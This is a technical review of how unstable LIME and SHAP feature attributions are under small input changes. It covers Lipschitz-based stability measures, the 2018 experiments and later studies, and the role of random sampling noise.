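# Instability of LIME and SHAP explanations under small input changes

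## How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction, and how their stability is measured

LIME and SHAP are widely used methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model, such as a credit decision or a classifier's label for an image. Both run the model on many altered copies of the input and work out from its outputs how much each feature mattered. The result, called an attribution, is a list of scores, one per feature. Researchers call any method that produces attributions an explainer. People use explainers to find faults in a model, and sometimes to justify a decision to the person it affects.

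Input-side instability is a large change in the attribution scores after a small change in the input, while the model stays the same. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added faint random noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The classifier's probability for its predicted digit moved by at most 0.0001, but the attributions for the two images differed considerably. Their companion workshop paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), reports that LIME was among the explainers whose attributions for a noisy digit changed dramatically, and that SHAP behaved similarly on tabular data.

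### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Its inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that even a very complicated model may behave almost linearly close to one input. A simple linear model, fitted only to that region, could then stand in for the complicated one, and a person could read its coefficients. To explain the prediction of a model $f$ at an input $x$, LIME takes four steps:

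1. **Sample.** It generates a large number of altered copies of $x$.
2. **Query.** It runs $f$ on every copy and records the prediction.
3. **Weight.** It gives each copy a weight that falls with the copy's distance from $x$.
4. **Fit.** It fits a linear model to the recorded predictions, counting heavily weighted copies more. The coefficients are the attribution.

The altered copies make up the neighbourhood on which the explanation rests. Formally, the last step solves a weighted least-squares problem:

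$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,\bigl(f(x_i)-\beta^{\top}z_i\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th altered copy, $z_i$ is a simplified description of it, $\pi_i$ is its weight and $\beta$ holds the coefficients, including an intercept. The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a mathematical study of the version of LIME for tabular data, reports that the penalty makes almost no difference at the usual sample size.

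By default, that version draws 5,000 samples and cuts each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each altered copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then a value inside that bin. The description $z_i$ records only whether each feature landed in the same bin as in $x$ (1) or in another (0). Under these defaults, a LIME score therefore describes a range of values, such as an age between 28 and 37, rather than the exact age.

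For example, suppose a model has one feature and predicts 0.8 and 0.6 for two copies in the same bin as $x$, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for three copies outside it. If we ignore the penalty, the feature's score is the fitted coefficient, which equals the difference between the two averages, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The weight of a copy depends on how many of its features fall outside the bins of $x$. If that number is $m_i$, then

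$$\pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{m_i}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width, the setting that controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The documentation of the LIME package gives the default as $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features. Garreau and von Luxburg write it as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which is about 15% larger: with 12 features, 3.0 instead of 2.6. Either way the neighbourhood is broad. Under the documented default, a copy that differs from $x$ in every single feature has a weight of $\exp(-d/1.125d)$, or about 0.41, however many features there are. A copy that matches $x$ in every bin has a weight of 1, so the most distant samples still count for two-fifths as much as the nearest.

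### SHAP and KernelSHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. This requires a value $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the features, meaning the model's average prediction when only the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$. The other features count as removed. Since most models cannot run with features missing, SHAP fills the gaps with values from background data, a set of reference inputs. (Whether those values should respect the correlations between features is a disputed choice, with its own effect on stability.)

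The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all subsets of the other features:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$D$ is the full set of $d$ features. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to the subset $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

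Two features are enough to work through by hand. Take the model $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+x_1x_2$, the input $x=(2,3)$ and a single background row, $(1,1)$. The four subsets have these values:

- with both features removed, $f(1,1)=3$
- with only the first kept, $f(2,1)=6$
- with only the second kept, $f(1,3)=5$
- with both kept, $f(2,3)=10$.

The first feature adds 6 − 3 = 3 when it joins first and 10 − 5 = 5 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The second adds 5 − 3 = 2 or 10 − 6 = 4, which averages to 3. The two values sum to 7, because Shapley values always add up to the difference between the prediction (here 10) and the background value (here 3).

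The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, and at 12 features it is already 4,096. KernelSHAP is a procedure for estimating the values of any model from a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression much like LIME's, if one chooses the weights correctly. In the notation of Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, the problem is

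$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Bigl(\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

with two constraints: $\beta_0$ must equal the value of the empty subset, and all the coefficients together must add up to the full prediction. In the two-feature example both one-feature subsets have the same weight. Without the second constraint the best fit would be $\beta_1=3$ and $\beta_2=2$. The coefficients have to sum to 7, so the regression adds 1 to each and arrives at 4 and 3, the same answer as before.

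KernelSHAP fits this regression to a sample of the possible feature subsets. For example, Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used 1,500 subsets for a dataset with 12 features and averaged the model's output for each subset over 40 background rows. Unlike LIME's weights, KernelSHAP's depend on the number of features in a subset, not on distance from $x$. With four features, a subset of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two has a weight of 0.125. Because distance doesn't affect the weights, KernelSHAP's neighbourhood extends as far as its background data.

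### The local Lipschitz estimate

To say how unstable an explainer is, researchers need a number. The usual one comes from calculus. The Lipschitz constant of a model is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied the same idea to the explainer, treating the attribution $E(x)$ as the output. They wanted a local version, because nobody expects two very different inputs to have similar explanations. For an input $x_i$ their estimate is

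$$\hat L(x_i)=\max_{x_j\in B_\epsilon(x_i)}\frac{\lVert E(x_i)-E(x_j)\rVert_2}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert_2}$$

where $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_i$. Every point in the ball is a candidate, whether or not it resembles real data.

This makes little sense for categorical features, where a tiny change is impossible. For such data they take the maximum over real examples instead. If $X$ is the test set, then

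$$\tilde L_X(x_i)=\max_{x_j\in X,\ 0<\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert E(x_i)-E(x_j)\rVert_2}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert_2}$$

This second version is easy to compute and compares only inputs that actually occur. But it is weaker, since it can miss instability between the test points, and it gives no result for an input with no neighbour within $\epsilon$.

If the input in the example above moves from $(2,3)$ to $(2.1,3)$, the Shapley values change from $(4,3)$ to $(4.4,3.1)$. The length of that change is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.1^2}\approx0.41$, and dividing it by the input's change of 0.1 gives a ratio of about 4.1. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest such ratio over all the neighbours examined.

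### Reading the estimate

A ratio of 4.1 can't be judged on its own. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wrote that no single value is ideal, and they used the estimate only to compare explainers. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) took the same literature to mean that the ratio should be close to 1. A linear model shows why that target is hard to defend. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$, its coefficient times its distance from the average. This value changes with $x_j$, and the largest possible ratio is the largest coefficient in absolute value. An explainer that reported the coefficients themselves would have a ratio of zero, though both explanations would describe the model correctly.

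The ratio also depends on the units of the inputs and outputs. Measuring the first feature of the example in units a tenth of the size turns 2 and 2.1 into 20 and 21. The Shapley values do not change, but the distance between the inputs grows from 0.1 to 1, so the ratio falls from 4.1 to 0.41. Rescaling the model's output multiplies the ratio by the same factor, so converting the output from a fraction to a percentage multiplies the ratio by 100. Estimates from two datasets are comparable only if the inputs and outputs have comparable scales.

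The same problem affects comparisons between LIME and SHAP, because their scores measure different things. A SHAP score is one feature's contribution to the gap between this prediction and the background average. LIME, with its bins switched off, returns a slope, the rate at which the prediction changes as the feature changes. The slopes of the example model at $(2,3)$ are 5 and 2, while the Shapley values are 4 and 3. The table shows how both change under the same small input step.

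| Score | At (2, 3) | At (2.1, 3) | Raw ratio | Ratio using shares of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (4, 3) | (4.4, 3.1) | 4.1 | 0.22 |
| Exact slopes | (5, 2) | (5, 2.1) | 1.0 | 0.14 |

The Shapley values look four times less stable on the raw ratio, though both rows are exact. Most of the gap disappears when each score is expressed as a share of the total. Patel compares the two explainers only in this normalised form, and points out that one difference remains. Shapley values must add up to the prediction minus the average, so if the prediction changes, at least one score must change too. LIME's intercept can absorb the change and leave the slopes as they were.

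Agarwal and colleagues proposed another fix, measuring the percentage change in each score instead of the absolute change. They also count only neighbours that receive the same predicted class. Percentages remove the difference in scale, but a feature whose score is close to zero can show a very large percentage change even when the actual change is too small to matter to users.

Finding the largest ratio is difficult because an explainer such as LIME has no gradient to follow and each evaluation takes thousands of model queries. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new trial point. They allowed 40 evaluations per input for LIME and SHAP, against 200 for explainers that need less computation, and searched a box extending 0.1 in each direction instead of a true ball. For an explainer without randomness, such a search can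 underestimate the real maximum but not overestimate it. Randomness can make the estimate too high. If two runs on one input typically differ by 0.01, a neighbour at a distance of 0.001 will show a ratio of about 10 even without any systematic change, and a search for the largest ratio tends to select these chance differences. The risk is greatest when each explanation uses few samples. In the self-explaining networks paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran LIME and SHAP with 100 samples unless they stated otherwise, far below LIME's default of 5,000.

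Finally, the estimate is a worst case. A single neighbour where the attribution changes sharply is enough to produce a high value, even if the attribution barely changes anywhere else. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents it alongside versions that average over the neighbourhood, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected change under small random perturbations to capture ordinary operating conditions. An average is suited to predicting how a typical customer's explanation will behave, while the maximum is more useful when the concern is a rare customer whose explanation is unstable, or a person deliberately looking for a favourable explanation.

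### Noise, input changes and disagreement

Three different observations can all lead someone to call an explanation unstable, and they need separate measurements.

Sampling noise is the variation between repeated runs of an explainer on the same input, caused only by the random draws. Patel measured it for a model that predicts income from census data, using 120 people from the test set. Between two runs on the same person, the share of the attribution assigned to age typically changed by 0.0009 with KernelSHAP and by 0.0044 with LIME, about five times as much.

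Input-side instability is how much an explanation changes between two neighbouring inputs. If each input gets its own random draws, the measured change also includes sampling noise. To separate the two, Patel reused the random seed when the input changed, and compared the resulting change in scores with the change between ordinary repeat runs. Patel changed the inputs by rounding each person's age to the middle of a broad band before the model received it. In raw units, KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its repeat-run noise under all six ways of drawing the bands, while LIME's did so under only two. This is not quite a test of near-identical inputs, because the coarsest bands shifted ages by more than six years on average, and for KernelSHAP the rounding also changed the background data. The same method can still be used for near-identical inputs. Without it, most of LIME's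 apparent response to the new ages would have looked like a real effect.

Disagreement between explainers is different from instability. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that, on the census income dataset that Patel used, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP tended to put more weight on work class, race and occupation. Two explainers can disagree on every input and still both be perfectly stable, because they measure different things about the model. The local Lipschitz estimate does not detect such disagreement.

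Researchers have proposed three causes of instability under small input changes. The first is random sampling. LIME and KernelSHAP both estimate their scores from a limited number of random queries, and Covert and Lee found that KernelSHAP's error consists almost entirely of variation between runs. The second is the neighbourhood that each method builds. A small change in the input can change which altered copies the explainer uses or how it describes them, for example when a value crosses the edge of one of LIME's bins. The third is the model itself, which may respond so differently at two nearby points that an accurate explanation would also have to change.

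## Experiments that compare explanations of nearly identical inputs

The claim that LIME and SHAP are unstable usually goes back to a short 2018 workshop paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Later teams mostly agree, but they disagree about whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in the models, neighbouring inputs and stability measures they chose.

### The 2018 experiments

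Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola began with synthetic data in two dimensions, where the whole model can be plotted. They used LIME and SHAP to explain the predictions of a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a straight line, and of a two-layer neural network. Both methods gave stable scores for the SVM. For the neural network, however, the scores of some neighbouring points differed considerably, and the two methods' scores often contradicted each other.

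The other experiments used real data:

| Data | Model | Explainers | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tabular datasets from the UCI repository | Random forest | LIME and SHAP | Worst point found by a search |
| COMPAS, records of criminal defendants | Logistic regression | LIME and SHAP | Real examples from the test set |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Convolutional neural network | LIME, occlusion and gradient-based methods | Noisy copies, then the worst point found by a search |
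| ImageNet, photographs | ResNet, a deep image classifier | Several, with results shown for one gradient-based method | Worst point found by a search |

The radius was 0.1 throughout, and the search budget was 40 evaluations per input for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the other explainers.

For each UCI dataset, they trained a random forest and estimated the local Lipschitz ratio at a random sample of test points. The sample size is 200 in the text but 100 in the caption of the results figure. This discrepancy affects the number of estimates in the plotted distributions, but not their individual values. In an example from the Boston housing data, the search found a neighbour extremely close to the original with a considerably different attribution.

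For COMPAS, whose features are categorical, the paper compares the roughly 600 real people in the test set with one another. It shows the attributions for the pair with the largest ratio in that set, so the example is extreme rather than typical.

When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to MNIST digits, the attributions from both LIME and occlusion changed dramatically. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the prediction falls. For each of 100 test digits, they then searched for the small change that altered the explanation most. Every method responded strongly to these changes, LIME most of all. They attributed this to how LIME handles images. It scores whole patches of pixels and keeps only a few of them, so the scores of many pixels change at once when a patch enters or leaves the explanation.

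Gradient-based methods, which compute a feature's importance from the slope of the model's output, can also be unstable. In the ImageNet experiment, the search found an altered photograph of a dog that looked the same as the original to the human eye. The model gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one version and 0.7307 for the other, yet the two gradient maps were very different. The search took too much computation to repeat on more than a few photographs of this size.

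Overall, they concluded that explainers which query the model on altered inputs are more prone to instability than those which use its gradients.

### What the 2018 design leaves mixed together

The UCI results are hard to interpret because a random forest is itself discontinuous. It averages many decision trees, and each tree splits the data at fixed thresholds, so the forest's prediction moves in steps. Suppose one tree in a forest of 100 changes its output from 0 to 1 when a person's income crosses a threshold. The forest's prediction then jumps by 0.01, and the total of the exact Shapley values jumps by the same amount. If the whole jump falls on one feature, the ratio of the change in the explanation to the distance between the inputs is 10 for two inputs 0.001 apart on either side of the threshold, and 100 for two inputs 0.0001 apart. The ratio has no upper limit, and the estimate depends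 on how close the search gets to a step. A high value for SHAP on a forest therefore doesn't show that SHAP is at fault.

By default, LIME groups feature values into bins, and an input's exact position within its bins has almost no effect on the samples LIME draws. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not report whether they left binning on. If binning was on, steps in the forest's predictions within a bin could not have caused LIME's instability. The instability would have had to come from inputs that crossed a bin edge or from random sampling.

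The 2018 paper also does not report whether the random seed was held fixed when the input changed. If it wasn't, the paper's ratios include sampling noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a new seed or a new sample of background data can change a SHAP attribution even when the model and the input stay the same. The 2018 paper has no baseline for this noise, which running each explainer twice on the same input would have provided.

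In the two-dimensional demonstration, the same explainers were stable on a nearly linear model and unstable on a curved one. This does not show whether the instability came from real changes in the model's behaviour or from sampling noise, because moving to a curved model introduces both. Sampling noise has little effect on explanations of a nearly linear model. If the sampled predictions all lie on a plane, LIME's regression finds the same plane whichever points it draws.

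The COMPAS experiment used logistic regression, which is smooth, so jumps in a forest's output cannot explain its result. Occlusion's attributions for noisy digits changed about as dramatically as LIME's even though occlusion draws no random samples, so random sampling can't be the only reason that methods of this type are unstable.

The evidence for ranking gradient-based methods above the others is weaker. The dataset-level comparison used a single digit classifier and compared raw ratios between explainers whose scores have different scales. LIME's smaller search budget probably made it look more stable, because 40 evaluations are less likely than 200 to find a bad neighbour. Sampling noise would have made it look less stable if the seeds varied. The paper doesn't show which effect was larger.

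*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) repeats the 2018 ranking but also describes a mathematical result that complicates it. Given the same Gaussian noise, a version of LIME for continuous data returns the same explanation, on average, as SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. With enough samples the two methods give the same answer, so any difference in stability between them must come from the number of samples or from their settings.

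### A comparison on models with known answers

In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) used two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes, on 20 tabular datasets. They explained the log odds instead of the predicted probability. The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other. For both models they are a sum with one term per feature, so the correct contribution of each feature is known exactly. In logistic regression, it is the feature's weight times its value.

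They tested LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which swaps a feature's value for values from other rows and averages the change in the output. LIME and KernelSHAP each used 5,000 samples. The average local Lipschitz values were:

| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.17 | 0.172 | 0.191 |
| Naive Bayes | 2.621 | 0.441 | 0.896 |

LIME's value was about 13 times SHAP's for logistic regression and 6 times for naive Bayes, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues called LIME the least robust of the three. (The formula in their paper has the model's output where the attribution should be. A ratio of outputs would be the same for every explainer, so the values in the table must come from the attributions.)

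However, the inputs they compared were far apart. They standardised the numerical features to a standard deviation of 1, then made only three neighbours per input by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 12 such features, a typical neighbour is $\sqrt{12}\approx3.5$ away from the original, well outside the 2018 radius of 0.1. At such distances random sampling adds very little to the ratio, so it probably doesn't explain LIME's high values. The bins might explain them, as might a difference in the size of the scores.

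Low values are not necessarily better here, because the correct contributions also change with the input. An average of 0.172 is not enough to tell whether SHAP's contributions changed at the same rate as the correct ones.

The same study also measured accuracy, by correlating each explainer's ranking of feature importance with the correct ranking. For logistic regression, the average correlation was 0.497 for LIME, 0.396 for SHAP and 0.55 for LPI. SHAP had the best Lipschitz value but the worst accuracy. LIME came closest to the correct scores on the study's two other similarity measures. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues concluded that robustness and accuracy are separate properties that researchers should study separately.

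The accuracy results also depended on how the data was scaled. Rescaling every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1 lowered LIME's correlation for logistic regression from 0.497 to 0.15, while SHAP's stayed at 0.397. The models themselves predicted about as well as before. The stability values come from standardised data, and another scaling could change them too.

### Relative input stability and the OpenXAI figures

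Relative input stability is the percentage-based measure that Agarwal and colleagues proposed to deal with this dependence on scale. It uses relative changes in the input as well as in the scores:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{E(x)-E(x')}{E(x)}\right\rVert_p}{\max\left(\left\lVert\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, $x'$ ranges over neighbours with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A higher value means a less stable explanation. In the earlier example, the input moved from $(2,3)$ to $(2.1,3)$ and the Shapley values moved from $(4,3)$ to $(4.4,3.1)$. The Shapley values changed by 10% and 3.3%, a combined change of 0.105, while the input changed by 5%, so the ratio is about 2.1. Measuring the first feature in units a tenth of the size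 doesn't change this ratio, but it does change the local Lipschitz ratio. However, relative changes depend on where a scale has its zero. A rise from 20 to 21 degrees Celsius is a 5% change, while the same rise in kelvins, from 293 to 294, is a change of about 0.3%. Switching from Celsius to kelvins would therefore make the explanation look about 15 times less stable.

Agarwal and colleagues took 100 test points from each of three datasets and made 50 slightly altered copies of each point. They compared LIME, SHAP, four gradient-based methods and a control that assigned scores at random. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on average, by 12.7%, on the versions of the measure based on the model's internal activations or output instead of its input. LIME used 1,000 samples and SHAP used 500, far fewer than the 5,000 used in the white-box study.

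Several of the same researchers built OpenXAI, a public benchmark of explainers with ready-trained models. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, reprinted its relative input stability values for LIME and SHAP:

| Dataset | Neural network: SHAP | Neural network: LIME | Logistic regression: SHAP | Logistic regression: LIME |
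|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 5.96 | 5.53 | 5.67 | 9.35 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 1.57 | 1.19 | 1.46 | 4.53 |
| COMPAS | 4.24 | 4.49 | 3.12 | 4.24 |
| Adult (census income) | 1.98 | 1.79 | 1.86 | 1.72 |

LIME was steadier on three of the four datasets for the neural networks, while SHAP was steadier on three of the four for logistic regression, which agrees with the white-box study. The clearest reversal is on the HELOC credit data, where LIME is steadier for one model and SHAP for the other. The values have no error margins, so the small gaps on the Adult data may mean little, but the gap for logistic regression on HELOC is much larger, at about 3.

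Scores close to zero might explain the reversal, because they inflate relative changes. Khan and colleagues also calculated astuteness, which does not have this weakness. It is the probability that two nearby inputs receive attributions no further apart than a chosen multiple of the distance between the inputs. They averaged it over multiples from 0.1 to 1.1, and higher values are better. On HELOC, LIME averaged 0.506 and SHAP 0.130 for the neural network, but LIME averaged 0.045 and SHAP 0.177 for logistic regression. The reversal also appears in astuteness, so it isn't just a result of dividing by small scores.

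LIME's relative instability rose on the logistic regression, while SHAP's fell slightly, from 1.57 to 1.46. Both should have risen if the model were just reacting more sharply to its inputs, so its steepness doesn't easily explain the result either. The cause is more likely to be something in how LIME's procedure interacts with that particular model, although the published figures don't identify it. The result also conflicts with the 2018 demonstration in two dimensions, in which LIME was more stable on the simpler model.

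The two measures favour the same explainer in only five of the eight combinations of dataset and model. On COMPAS, SHAP has better relative input stability for both models, while LIME has better astuteness for both. For logistic regression on Adult, the results are reversed. Astuteness uses absolute differences, which gives an advantage to an explainer that produces smaller scores. Which explainer is more stable can depend on the model, the data and the measure, so comparisons should specify all three.

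### Realistic neighbours and other kinds of noise

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, examined how the choice of neighbours affects the result. They tested DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and layerwise relevance propagation, which use a neural network's internal structure. They excluded LIME and SHAP because of their "known instability", citing the 2018 workshop paper among others, so their study is not independent evidence against either method.

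For each input they generated 100 neighbours and dropped those that the model put in a different class. The robustness score was the average rank correlation between the input's attributions and those of its neighbours. The score compares only the order of the features, not the size of their attributions.

The study made neighbours in two ways. One added random noise to the numerical features and occasionally changed a category. The other kept the neighbours realistic by moving the input a small step towards a representative real example from a nearby part of the data. All three explainers scored higher with the realistic neighbours. If LIME and SHAP behave the same way, the 2018 searches overstated the instability users would see in practice, because they allowed any point within the radius, however implausible. But the score does not adjust for distance, so part of the improvement could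 be because the realistic neighbours were closer to the original input.

Vascotto and colleagues combined the three explainers into a single ranking and treated a score below 0.80 as not robust. Even with realistic neighbours, the explanations fell below that threshold for 29.5% of the test inputs in the Adult data and 28.0% in HELOC. Explainers with access to the model's internals may be more stable than LIME and SHAP, but users still can't assume that the order of the features will hold.

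Pawlicki (2024), in *Towards Quality Measures for xAI algorithms*, varied the type of noise instead and tested only SHAP. The experiments applied three types of noise at four strengths to four datasets. According to *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026), the three types were shuffling feature values at random, replacing values with the median, and adding Gaussian noise. Shuffling had the greater effect on the SHAP scores, and stability differed between datasets.

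Shuffling is also the least useful type of noise for testing nearly identical inputs. A record given another person's income and age may describe a very different case, and its SHAP scores should then change. Low-strength Gaussian noise comes closest to the 2018 tests.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), a follow-up to the study by Vascotto and colleagues, brings LIME and SHAP back into the comparison. In an appendix, it applies both of them and DeepLIFT to the same neural network. On a bank-marketing dataset and on HELOC, the robustness scores of LIME and SHAP were on average much lower than DeepLIFT's, and the pattern held across the other datasets. These results support the 2018 conclusion that explainers which only query the model are less stable than those which use its internals, and extend it from images to tabular data. However, DeepLIFT uses no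 random sampling, so noise between runs of LIME and SHAP may account for part of the gap.

Studies disagree about whether LIME or SHAP is more robust. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compares LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time. LIME was the most robust of the three and KernelSHAP the least, the reverse of the white-box study. KernelSHAP did better in extreme cases, where its values spiked less than those of feature ablation, so the ranking depends partly on whether typical or worst-case behaviour is measured. LIME's explanations also had low faithfulness to the model under the kernel settings used, so their robustness is not a reason to prefer them.

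Patel's seed-matched comparison offers some support for the basic 2018 finding, more clearly for KernelSHAP than for LIME, though it used larger changes to the input. Patel also tested whether LIME's $R^2$, which measures how well its linear model fits the sampled predictions, could warn users of instability. The $R^2$ stayed almost constant in conditions where the attributions changed, so it would not have alerted a user who relied on it as a quality check.

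All these recent studies use tabular data, so the 2018 results for images have no equally recent counterpart among them.

Conti and colleagues left the input unchanged and ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 test inputs from four datasets. LIME and SHAP used the same background data and the same number of samples. They counted how many of the top-ranked features kept a reliable order across the runs. With a random forest, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's on every input in two of the datasets, on 96% of inputs in the third and on 74% in the fourth. A comparison of neighbouring inputs that draws new random samples each time will therefore tend to add more noise to LIME's result than to SHAP's.

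## The case that random sampling causes the instability

LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, so running either twice on the same input usually gives two different attributions. Some of the difference between the attributions for two neighbouring inputs must therefore be noise. In the strongest version of this view, noise accounts for nearly all of the measured instability. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, call agreement between repeated runs a necessary condition for similar inputs to receive similar explanations.

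The effect of random sampling is clearest with LIME's default settings for tabular data. An input's position within its bins hardly affects the samples, so two inputs in the same bins have almost identical expected attributions. Any sizeable difference between their actual attributions therefore comes from random sampling.

### Why noise inflates the Lipschitz ratio

Let $m(x)$ be the mean attribution for an input $x$, the average over infinitely many runs. A single run returns $E(x)=m(x)+e(x)$, where the error $e(x)$ averages to zero. The difference between one run at $x$ and one run at a neighbour $x'$ is then

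$$E(x)-E(x')=\bigl[m(x)-m(x')\bigr]+\bigl[e(x)-e(x')\bigr]$$

Squaring the length of this difference and averaging over runs makes most of the cross terms vanish. The first bracket is a constant and the errors average to zero, so their product averages to zero. If the two runs are independent, the product of $e(x)$ and $e(x')$ does too. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert^2=\lVert m(x)-m(x')\rVert^2+V(x)+V(x')$$

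where $V(x)$ is the total variance, the sum of the variances of the individual scores at $x$. Correlations between the scores of different features make no difference, because the squared length adds up each score's change separately.

Let $\delta$ be the distance between the inputs. If the mean attribution changes smoothly, its change shrinks with $\delta$, so its contribution to the Lipschitz ratio stays bounded. The sampling variances $V(x)$ and $V(x')$ do not shrink with $\delta$, so noise contributes about $\sqrt{V(x)+V(x')}/\delta$, which grows without limit as the inputs approach each other.

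Suppose an explainer scores 10 features and each score has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs. The total variance is 10 × 0.02² = 0.004. The difference between two independent runs has twice that variance, so they typically differ by √0.008, or about 0.09. Even if the true explanation doesn't change, the ratio of explanation change to input change is about 0.9 for inputs 0.1 apart, 8.9 at 0.01 and 89 at 0.001. Sampling noise falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so if each run used 1,000 samples, reducing the ratio at 0.001 from 89 to 0.9 would take 10 million per run.

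At larger distances, the same noise can have little effect. In the earlier two-feature example, the exact Shapley values have a ratio of 4.12 along the first feature at any distance. Adding an error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each score raises the typical ratio to only 4.14 at a distance of 0.1, but to 40 at 0.001. The 2018 searches could pick points very close to the original, so noise could have dominated some of their highest estimates if the random seed changed between evaluations.

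### Repeated runs on the same input

The noise is easy to observe, since it only takes running an explainer several times without changing anything. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, distinguished three sources of uncertainty in LIME:

- the random draw of samples
- the choice of settings, such as the number of samples and how far they spread
- differences between data points in how credible LIME makes the model look.

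One experiment tested the effect of LIME's random sampling on synthetic data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and three features determined the label within each region. The researchers trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region and recorded the top three features each time. The selected features differed between runs. LIME also tended to select the features that the tree used for its splits over those that mattered inside the region, and more runs would not correct that error. For one point, sampling from an area a tenth as wide recovered much of the local signal.

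Other cases showed little or no noise. For one newsgroup post, LIME chose the same three words in all 100 runs. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 50 times on each of two criminal defendants in the COMPAS records, and the same five features came up consistently for both. Noise may therefore not be the main reason for the large differences that the 2018 experiments found between similar COMPAS defendants. The comparison is loose, though, because the 2018 study explained a logistic regression and measured scores, while Zhang and colleagues explained a random forest and recorded only which features LIME selected.

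Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, found more variation. They trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. They then ran LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 samples per run, and recorded the top five features each time. Only three features made the top five in every run.

They also measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The table shows the average over all pairs among 20 runs, for the tumour model and for a neural network that predicts sepsis from hospital records:

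| Features compared | Tumour, 30 features | Sepsis, patient 1, 600 features | Sepsis, patient 2, 600 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Top 2 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Top 3 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

In the tumour case, the top two features were always the same pair, but their order varied. A value of 0.61 means that one of them came first in 15 of the 20 runs and the other in 5. The sepsis results are much worse, but 1,000 samples is very few for estimating the effects of 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 time points).

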